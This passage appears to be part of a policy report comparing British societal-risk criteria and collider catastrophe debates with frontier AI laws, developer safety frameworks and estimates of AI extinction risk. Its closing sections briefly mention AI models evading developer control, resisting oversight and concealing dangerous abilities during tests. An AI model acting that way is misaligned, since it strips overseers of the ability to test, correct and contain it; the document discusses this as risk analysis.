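Some people at Brookhaven and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, discussed an "asteroid test", under which a new risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk. An asteroid 10 kilometres wide hits the Earth about once in 100 million years, and Kent estimated the resulting chance of human extinction at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion per year. He found the test unconvincing because an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not defend itself by saying that everyone dies eventually.

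Kapusta raised a different difficulty, which is that the collider's odds are unlike those of a lottery. Somebody eventually wins a lottery, but RHIC might run forever without a disaster. Unlike the frequency of a reactor accident, the probability mostly describes uncertainty about whether the laws of nature allow dangerous strangelets. If strangelets are impossible, another ten years of collisions adds no danger, but if they form easily, most of the danger comes in the first few runs. A yearly figure for RHIC is therefore only an average over these possibilities, though it is still relevant to deciding whether to switch the machine on.

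### Survival as evidence

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, argued that the Earth's survival is poor evidence that disasters that destroy planets are rare, because nobody would be here to observe the Earth if it had already been destroyed. Even if such disasters destroyed most planets within 10,000 years, everyone still alive would be on a planet that had escaped by luck.

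They proposed a way round this. If natural disasters often destroyed planets, most intelligent species would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed relatively late, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. From this they inferred that natural disasters destroy a planet at most about once in a billion years. They assumed that accelerators were at least 1,000 times less likely than natural collisions to cause such a disaster. This gave an upper limit on the risk from accelerators of 1 in a trillion per year, which they called "reassuringly small".

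In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, Kent replied that the Earth's age does not show this. The calculation works only if a disaster can prevent a planet from forming as easily as it can destroy an existing one, and a strangelet that passed through before the solar system existed would be gone by the time the planets formed. He added that on cautious assumptions the factor of 1,000 might be only 10.

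The problem of biased evidence is less serious for strangelets than for the collapse of empty space. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that astronomers can see both very old stars and planets that orbit other stars, and that people on Earth could still have observed the destruction of either. The limit from exploding stars uses evidence of this kind. A collapse of empty space would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see one before it reached them.

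### Errors in the calculation itself

A calculated probability is reliable only if the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put the point as a formula:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at 1 in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is, the possible flaw adds a 1 in a million chance of disaster. The overall chance is then about a thousand times the reported one. The same possible flaw would hardly change a calculated risk of 10%.

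Ord and colleagues argued that 1 in 1,000 is not an exaggerated rate of error. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The calculation by Dar and colleagues needs about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the calculation would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is more than a million times the yearly chance of disaster that the calculation was meant to establish.

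Ord and colleagues then turned to the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN. The LHC Safety Assessment Group's *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) had found no risk from black holes, strangelets or the other feared objects. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 1 in 10^40. Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. With 6.5 billion people at risk, the chance of disaster would then have to be below 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified such a low figure.

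The result depends almost entirely on this last probability, and they admitted that hardly anybody has any idea what it is. It need not be large, since an arithmetical slip in the calculation about exploding stars would not give strangelets a negative charge. In the earlier example, if the chance of disaster after a flaw were 1 in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the overall risk would be 2 in a billion, only double the reported figure. The theoretical arguments that Jaffe and colleagues relied on also bear on this probability, because they would remain even if the evidence from cosmic rays failed.

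Several independent arguments therefore give more assurance than one very precise calculation. Ord and colleagues praised a 2008 study of black holes at the LHC by Steven Giddings and Mangano for offering three. Giddings and Mangano argued that such black holes would evaporate. If they did not, cosmic rays would already have made charged ones that stopped inside the Earth without harming it. If black holes could somehow also lose their charge, any that grew fast enough to threaten the Earth would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. But the three arguments share some physics, so they could all fail for the same reason, as a reactor's backup pumps can.

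*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses critics' worry that this reasoning would let people block almost any activity by claiming that it might cause a big enough disaster. Ord and colleagues answered that dropping a pencil has no plausible way of destroying the world, so not dropping it is just as likely to do so and the two risks cancel out. They also applied their formula to their own method and found that, even if it had a 90% chance of being wrong, a reported risk of 1 in a billion should still rise to about 1 in 10 million.

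### The British criteria at eight billion deaths

HSE and ONR did not write their criteria for human extinction, but the arithmetic is simple. The HSE point permits accidents with 50 or more deaths once in 5,000 years. Eight billion is 160 million times as many deaths. On a line of slope −1, the permitted frequency must be 160 million times lower:

(1 / 5,000) / 160,000,000 = 1.25 in a trillion per year

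On a line of slope −2, it falls by that factor twice, to about 8 in 10^21. Target 9 starts at 100 deaths, and eight billion is 80 million times as many. A line of slope −1 through the BSL therefore gives

(1 / 100,000) / 80,000,000 = 1.25 in 10 trillion per year

Target 9 has no such line, so read literally it permits an accident that kills everyone once every 100,000 years. The HSE point, read the same way, permits one every 5,000 years.

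| Criterion | Permitted frequency for 8 billion deaths, per year | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| HSE point, read literally | 1 in 5,000 | 1.6 million |
| Target 9 BSL, read literally | 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 |
| HSE point, slope −1 | 1.25 in 10^12 | 0.01 |
| Target 9 BSL, slope −1 | 1.25 in 10^13 | 0.001 |
| Target 9 BSO, slope −1 | 1.25 in 10^15 | 0.00001 |
| HSE point, slope −2 | 8 in 10^21 | 6 in 10^11 |
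| Dutch line, slope −2 | 1.6 in 10^23 | 1.3 in 10^13 |

The BSO line comes out close to Kent's 1 in 10^15, because both start from strict policies on radiation and keep expected deaths constant.

The criteria cannot reasonably be applied literally to accidents that would kill everyone. Kent cites a report that Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime atomic bomb project, would have stopped the first test if the chance of a global catastrophe had been more than 3 in a million. The BSL would permit a chance more than three times as high every year. Limits on individual risk do not help much. When an accident kills everyone, each person's risk equals the accident's frequency, so HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 for members of the public would only halve the frequency that the HSE point permits.

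Whether RHIC would pass depends on how the criteria are read. The main upper limit on the risk, derived from exploding stars, is 2 in a billion per year. This is 5,000 times lower than the BSL but 1,600 times higher than the line of slope −1 through the HSE point. For lead collisions at the LHC, Dar and colleagues found a safety margin about 53,000 times smaller using their method. That raises the limit to roughly 1 in 10,000 per year, which would not meet even the BSL. They advised finding further arguments for safety before those experiments began.

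### What the extrapolation assumes

Lines with slopes of −1 and −2 through the HSE point give limits that differ by a factor of ten at 500 deaths, but by a factor of 160 million at eight billion. Even changing the slope from −1 to −1.1 would make the limit for extinction almost seven times stricter. The evidence about public attitudes is far too rough to distinguish between those slopes. The gas industry's graph of the HSE line, published by IGEM, stops at 1,000 deaths, and extinction would involve eight million times as many.

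All these criteria are based on accidents that society survives. After Flixborough, hospitals treated the injured, officials held inquiries and other plants changed their practices. On a line of slope −1, the death of everyone counts as exactly as bad as 160 million separate accidents with 50 deaths each, although people could recover and learn from each of those. The case for a steeper slope is strongest for an accident that would kill everyone, but no criterion based on Canvey Island can show how much steeper it should be.

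The lines also give no weight to people who would never be born. If Kent's 10^17 future lives were added to N, the limit drawn from the HSE point with a slope of −1 would fall to about 1 in 10^19 per year. Target 9 doesn't even count everyone alive, because ONR's 2014 rules include only deaths in the UK. Extinction would then count as about 69 million deaths, and the BSL line would permit it more than a hundred times as often as if deaths worldwide were counted.

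Each limit also applies to a single site or activity. Chemical works in different towns mostly threaten different people, but every activity that could cause extinction threatens the same eight billion people. If a thousand laboratories each used the full allowance of 1.25 in a trillion, the total risk would be 1.25 in a billion. A criterion for extinction would have to cover all such activities together.

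Nobody could check whether an activity met these figures. A frequency of 1.25 in a trillion per year means once in 800 billion years, almost 60 times the age of the universe. RHIC's quarter century without a disaster would rule out only frequencies above about 1 in 8 per year. It would not rule out even those if a strangelet could grow unnoticed for many years, a concern that *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) describes. If a safety argument had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, it would meet the limit only if the chance of disaster, given a flaw, were below about 1 in 800 million. A regulator would therefore have to judge whether the reasons for thinking a disaster impossible were good and independent of one another. ONR, in its 2026 draft, similarly asks operators to support a claim of "practical elimination" with more than a low calculated frequency.

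## What the criteria imply for advanced AI

American state laws on frontier models, the most advanced large general-purpose AI models, use death tolls close to those in British safety regulation, but they set no limit on how often a disaster may happen. The companies that build these models have mostly not set such a limit either. Some researchers want one, while others think nobody can estimate the risk well enough to use it.

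### Death counts without frequencies

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

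The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois has adopted almost identical wording (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

California and New York started with a higher threshold. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed a draft of SB 53 that referred to more than 100 people. New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act with a threshold of 100 or more, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

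| Rule | Size of accident | Highest permitted frequency |
|---|---|---|
| HSE point | 50 or more deaths | 1 in 5,000 per year |
| Target 9 BSL | 100 or more deaths, immediate or eventual | 1 in 100,000 per year |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | none stated |
| RAISE Act as first passed | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries | none stated, but no "unreasonable risk" |

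Unlike the British numbers, the American ones determine which dangers a company has to write about. A developer with revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarise its assessments when it releases a model, and report serious incidents. If one company's model had a 1 in 10 chance per year of killing 60 people and another's had a 1 in 1,000 chance, both companies would have the same duties, provided both risks counted as foreseeable and material.

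The first version of the RAISE Act came closer to a limit, because it banned companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended act has no such ban. New York can fine a large developer that fails to follow its own framework up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million for later failures, but the developer decides how strict that framework is.

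European rules also let the company decide how much risk is acceptable. The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. Under the code, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign agree to describe and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, they must define measurable tiers of risk in advance, based on what a model can do. Defining the tiers in advance makes it harder for a company to relax its standard just before a launch, but it can still choose a lenient standard at the start.

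### What developers use instead

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, checked whether developers had set numerical limits for themselves. They scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. No company stated how much risk it would accept as a combination of severity and probability.

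xAI and OpenAI defined levels of serious harm but did not say what probability of such harm would be too high. xAI set its threshold for misuse at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion of damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Google DeepMind explicitly declined to set criteria for acceptable risk from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, because it considered its thresholds for them exploratory.

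The scores measure written commitments, so a company might be more careful in practice than its framework suggests. They also depend on the evaluators' view that AI companies should manage risk as older industries do. But the documents state no probability, and that finding does not depend on how the evaluators weighted their criteria.

Developers mostly rely on capability thresholds. A company decides in advance that if a model can do a specified dangerous thing, the company must add certain safeguards or stop. For example, one threshold OpenAI set for AI that improves itself is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A company can test for capabilities directly, whereas the chance of a disaster also depends on who uses the model, what they want, and how well society can defend itself.

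British nuclear regulation once used a similar substitute. Its principle P44 limited releases of radioactive material instead of deaths, but the inspectorate tied the size of those releases to an expected number of cancer deaths. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that capability thresholds mainly show that harm is possible, and often leave out what determines how likely it is. Without a link to expected deaths, nobody can tell whether a capability threshold is strict or lenient.

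Companies also judge a model by its marginal risk, which is the danger it adds to some baseline. The baseline could be a world without AI, the company's previous model or a competitor's current one. This makes sense for some dangers, since a model that repeats what is in standard chemistry textbooks adds little danger. SB 53 similarly excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form.

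Judging each new model against those already available can let risk build up, because the baseline rises with each release. If each model raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe by 10% compared with the models already available, every release looks like a small change, but after 25 of them the chance is almost 11 times as high. Ziosi and colleagues warn of this kind of gradual increase. Stelling and colleagues found that both OpenAI and Anthropic had clauses allowing them to take competitors' practices into account. Anthropic's clause allowed it to consider lowering its safeguards if another developer had already released something equally dangerous without them, on the grounds that its own contribution to the risk would then be small.

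A British chemical company could not use that argument to excuse its own plant, because its duty covers the risk it creates, regardless of the risk from neighbouring plants. Ziosi and colleagues describe a rule in European transport under which a new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. This rule also compares new with old, but it keeps total risk from rising only if each new system replaces an old one, and a new AI model is usually added to those already in use.

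### Should there be a numerical limit?

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that companies define an acceptable level of risk, use it to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds for decisions about particular models. It says regulators should eventually set the acceptable level of risk, because they have more legitimacy than the companies.

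As an invented example, suppose the limit is a 1 in 100,000 chance per year that a model helps cause an attack killing 100 or more people. Ten groups a year try to make a biological weapon, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without AI, so the existing risk is 1 in 1,000 per year. A model that doubled every group's chance would add another 1 in 1,000, which is 100 times the limit. The company could release it only with safeguards that blocked 99% of the added risk. A model that raised each group's chance by 1%, from 1 in 10,000 to 1.01 in 10,000, would be exactly at the limit without safeguards, so the capability threshold would be set there.

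The result depends on the number of groups and their chances of success, which nobody knows well. If there were 100 groups instead of ten, the model could be only a tenth as helpful to them. Governments may know more than companies about the groups, while companies know more about their models. Koessler and colleagues therefore want the risk estimate to inform the capability threshold without determining it.

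Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in stating a limit anyway. Measuring risks in the same unit, such as expected deaths, would let a company compare the dangers from cyberattacks and biological weapons and spend its safety budget where it would do most good. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk a model turned out to have was acceptable. But a company that wants to release a model has a reason to produce a low estimate. ONR similarly worries about operators refining calculations just to meet a target. As one remedy, Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate different steps of an attack, so that none of them controls the final estimate.

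Other industries offer no obvious number to copy. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year. The figures that they and Ziosi and colleagues give for British nuclear power, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million per year, are the limits for the risk to one person. Target 9 covers accidents that kill many people, so it is closer to the disasters that AI laws describe.

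Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, are much more critical of AI companies. They work at the AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, and focus mainly on military uses of AI. They argue that developers have borrowed terms such as "safety case" from engineering without adopting the standards that go with them. In established fields, a safety case shows that a particular system, used in a particular place, meets a limit that somebody else has set. Developers instead make general claims, for instance that a model will not cause a large-scale catastrophe, without specifying a number or a use.

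They contrast this with safety integrity levels, which engineers use for equipment such as emergency shutdown systems. At the highest level, the equipment may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. They also draw on Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis who worked on the atomic bomb and then on nuclear power. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should measure a risk and elected institutions should decide whether to accept it. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of a 1 in 10,000 risk of death per person per year, the same as HSE's later limit for the public.

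Khlaaf and Myers West are right that companies have taken over a decision that regulators make in other industries. In aviation, as Ziosi and colleagues note, the US regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. But the frameworks contain no comparable number, so it is hard to say how far AI standards fall short. Khlaaf and Myers West also consider extinction risk speculative and think that companies have used it to justify a race with China. They want the old criteria applied to systems that people already use, and would not accept an estimate of extinction risk as a reason for new ones.

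Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commented on the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index in December 2025. He asked for proof that companies could reduce the yearly risk of losing control of AI to 1 in 100 million, which he described as in line with requirements for nuclear reactors. This limit is ten times lower than the BSO in Target 9 and 1,000 times lower than the BSL. However, a reactor accident would not kill everyone. If losing control of AI did, Russell's limit would permit 80 expected deaths a year. That is about 8,000 times as many as the line of slope −1 through the HSE point would permit if extended to the world's population.

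Max Tegmark, who wrote with Bostrom about collider disasters, has made a similar proposal. In May 2025 he told *The Guardian* that companies should calculate the chance of losing control of superintelligent AI before they build it, just as Arthur Compton's colleagues calculated the risk of the first atomic bomb test. His own estimate was about 90%. A risk that high would exceed both a limit of 1 in 100,000 and one of 1 in 100 million, so the exact limit matters only if somebody can make a convincing case that the risk is very small.

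Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that such calculations mean anything. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they compare three ways to estimate a probability. An insurer can count past car crashes, but there are no past extinctions by AI. An astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from physics, but no comparable theory exists for AI. That leaves personal judgement, and a forecaster's good record on elections or wars doesn't show that they can judge events this rare. They conclude that governments should not base policy on these numbers.

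This objection is strong against using a single probability of extinction as a pass mark, but weaker for narrower risks. Ziosi and colleagues describe work in which researchers divided nine kinds of AI-assisted cyberattack into steps, made estimates for each step assuming no AI, and used test results to judge how much AI would help attackers. Such attacks already happen, so analysts can compare parts of the model with experience, whereas loss of control has no such history to compare against.

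### Comparing extinction estimates with Target 9

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate that the risk of human extinction from AI within a decade was above 10%, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #81*. Spread evenly over ten years, a 10% risk is about 1% per year, roughly 1,000 times the BSL in Target 9.

Others have given much lower figures. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power within 100 years was 5%. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), by Ezra Karger and colleagues, describes a 2022 forecasting tournament. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, gave a median of 0.38%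 for extinction by AI before 2100, and experts gave 3%. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for work on neural networks, has said that AI is less likely to wipe out humanity than an asteroid. Kent put the asteroid risk at no more than 1 in 100 million per year.

| Estimate | Averaged per year | Compared with the BSL |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger: above 10% in ten years | about 1 in 100 | 1,000 times higher |
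| Surveyed AI researchers: 5% in 100 years | about 1 in 2,000 | 50 times higher |
| Superforecasters: 0.38% by 2100 | about 1 in 20,000 | 5 times higher |
| LeCun: below the risk from an asteroid | below 1 in 100 million | more than 1,000 times lower |

Only LeCun's view would put AI within the BSL, and it would also meet Russell's limit. The superforecasters' figure, which people often cite as reassuring, meets neither limit. They made it before ChatGPT was released, and the same group expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, ten years later than it did. This error weakens any reassurance based on slow progress, though it does not show that they were wrong about extinction.

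Hubinger's estimate also exceeds the limit on individual risk, which does not depend on how large accidents are weighed. Since extinction would kill everyone, each person's risk would also be 1% per year. That is 100 times the most that HSE tolerates for a member of the public and ten times the most it tolerates for a worker. The superforecasters' figure is about half the limit for the public.

### Is the comparison fair?

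Target 9 applies to one licensed site, whereas these estimates cover the world's whole AI industry. Dividing the 1% equally among five developers would give each 0.2%, or 200 times the BSL. Dividing it among models instead, if the industry released 50 a year, would give an average of 1 in 5,000 per model, or 20 times the BSL. These divisions bring each unit closer to the BSL without making anybody safer, which is the partition problem that Evans and Verlander identified in criterion lines. A fairer comparison for the industry may be the limit that HSE proposed in 1988 for a whole national programme of reactors, which was one considerable accident in 10,000 years, and Hubinger's figure is 100 times that limit.

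A yearly rate is also a poor measure of the danger from AI. A reactor can fail in any year of its life, so its risk builds up steadily. Much of the danger from AI may come from a single change, when developers first build systems that people cannot control. If humanity got through that safely, the risk could fall sharply. Hubinger considered current models low-risk, so the 10% mostly concerns systems that do not exist yet, and spreading it evenly over the years exaggerates the danger today and understates it later. Comparing whole periods is better. A nuclear site exactly at the BSL for 60 years would have a 0.06% chance of an accident causing 100 or more deaths, and 10% is about 170 times that.

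Some of the estimated risk may come from people who use AI as a weapon. Analyses for Target 9 can leave out deliberate attacks, as EDF and AREVA's did for sabotage and aircraft crashes at Hinkley Point C. Attackers look for the weakest defence and try again when they fail, so past frequencies are a poor guide. If half of Hubinger's figure came from misuse, only the other half would be comparable with accident risk. The developer would still have to deal with misuse, since California and New York count expert help with a weapon as part of the developer's risk. But it would need different evidence, such as how well safeguards resist people trying to defeat them.

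Applying all three adjustments at once shows how much they matter. Start with the chance over the whole period, compare it with a nuclear site's 60 years at the BSL, divide by five developers and leave out half for misuse:

| Estimate | Chance over the period | Divided by 0.06% | After sharing among five developers | After removing half for misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | 10% | 167 | 33 | 17 |
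| Surveyed AI researchers | 5% | 83 | 17 | 8 |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 6.3 | 1.3 | 0.6 |

Even with these generous adjustments, Hubinger's estimate remains well above the BSL, while the superforecasters' estimate is just below it. The comparison is also generous because Target 9 puts the death of 100 people and the death of everyone in the same category. The estimates also leave out AI disasters that would kill thousands or millions of people but not everyone, which would count towards the target.

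Benefits are harder to adjust for. HSE tolerates risks partly because of the benefits they bring, and AI might prevent far more deaths than a power station. But a 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Another year of AI development would not make up for that in expected deaths even if it prevented all of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur worldwide each year. At the superforecasters' figure, the expected toll is about 400,000 deaths a year, and better medicine could plausibly save more people than that. How much the benefits matter depends on which estimate is right, and on whether developers could provide most of the benefits more slowly or with less dangerous systems.

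The remaining objection is that none of these estimates is like the result of a probabilistic safety analysis. The analysis for Hinkley Point C also relied on some judgements, but ONR could check its steps, and the analysts could change an input and see how the result changed. Nobody can examine a personal estimate of extinction in that way. This objection matters more than the others because the estimates in the table differ so much. Over the whole period, the superforecasters' figure is lower than Hubinger's by a factor of 26, and LeCun's view would make the risk much lower still.

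One response is to give the alarming estimate only a little weight. Suppose a regulator thought there was a 1 in 100 chance that the risk was 1% per year, and that otherwise there was no risk. The average risk would be 1 in 10,000 per year, still ten times the BSL. It would fall to the BSL only if the regulator gave the estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. Ord and colleagues made a similar calculation for flawed safety arguments about colliders. But Narayanan and Kapoor could object that the weight is as much a guess as the estimate, and that anyone could use this method to make a far-fetched fear look important. The calculation is useful only if there are other reasons to take the danger seriously.

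Estimates of the risk from advanced AI are too weak to show that it exceeds the British limit by exactly 1,000 times, and they are also too weak to support confident claims of safety. If a company cannot trust an estimate of 10%, it cannot trust one of 0.0001% produced in the same way. A British nuclear operator could not get a licence by arguing that the chance of a meltdown was impossible to calculate. It would have to show by some other means that the plant was safe, or change the design. Uncertainty about the risk from AI likewise does not excuse developers from producing evidence.

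### What R2P2 advises when nobody knows the risk

HSE expected to face hazards whose risks it could not calculate. R2P2 adopts the precautionary principle for hazards with high scientific uncertainty, so a lack of certainty does not justify failing to take preventive action. It distinguishes uncertainty about how likely the harm is from uncertainty about what the harm would be. Where the likelihood and the nature of the harm are both fairly well understood, analysts can do an ordinary risk assessment and test their assumptions. As either becomes less certain, they have to make more cautious assumptions that they cannot test.

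HSE recommends constructing credible scenarios, which can range from the most likely outcome to the worst case, depending on the uncertainty and how serious the harm would be. The regulator then asks what would control the danger in each scenario. If the likelihood is unknown and the consequences would be severe and irreversible, the consequences should carry more weight in the decision.

Regulators still don't have to act on every fear. In a 2002 paper on the precautionary principle, the government's Interdepartmental Liaison Group on Risk Assessment wanted good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, based on evidence or a plausible account of its cause. The particle colliders help show how demanding that condition is. Physicists could answer the fear of strangelets with theory and with the survival of the Moon and the stars. AI developers have no similar natural experiment to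 show that advanced AI is safe.

There are also specific accounts of how AI could kill many people. Legislators in California and New York wrote three of them into law. Developers' frameworks include thresholds for help with biological weapons and for models that resist oversight. These accounts may prove wrong, but they describe sequences of events that people can investigate and interrupt. That seems enough to meet the condition for precaution, though it does not establish what the precaution should be.

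R2P2 says precautions should be in proportion to the danger, and too much caution can also do harm. Delaying a model might delay a treatment, much as Fingleton argued that delaying a reactor prolongs the burning of gas. Stopping all development would be a much larger step than testing a model before release, and would need a stronger case. British law already provides a starting point for the smaller steps, because an operator that creates a risk has to show that it has done what is reasonably practicable. If the same duty applied to AI, a developer would have to explain which further safeguards it had considered and why it had rejected them, and it could not defend itself by saying that a competitor had done less.

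Some of the evidence could be numerical measurements of safeguards rather than estimates of extinction risk. Stelling and colleagues found no company that had set a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as stopping at least 99% of attempts to get round them. A regulator could require such a standard. If a safeguard faced 300,000 independent and realistic attempts without a failure, the regulator could be 95% confident that its failure rate was below 1 in 100,000. Automated tests could include that many attempts, although real attackers would look for methods the tests had missed.

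The same approach does not work for loss of control, because a developer cannot safely repeat the event and a model might conceal a dangerous ability during a test. The evidence would have to come from several sources, such as research into the model's inner workings, how it behaves when it shows no sign of detecting a test, and whether separate systems would contain it if it misbehaved. A regulator would need to know whether one mistake could defeat all of those systems, as with a reactor's backup pumps. Ziosi and colleagues report that the EU's code of practice also calls for a safety margin to allow for errors in testing and for abilities that appear later, but they found that companies often left it out.
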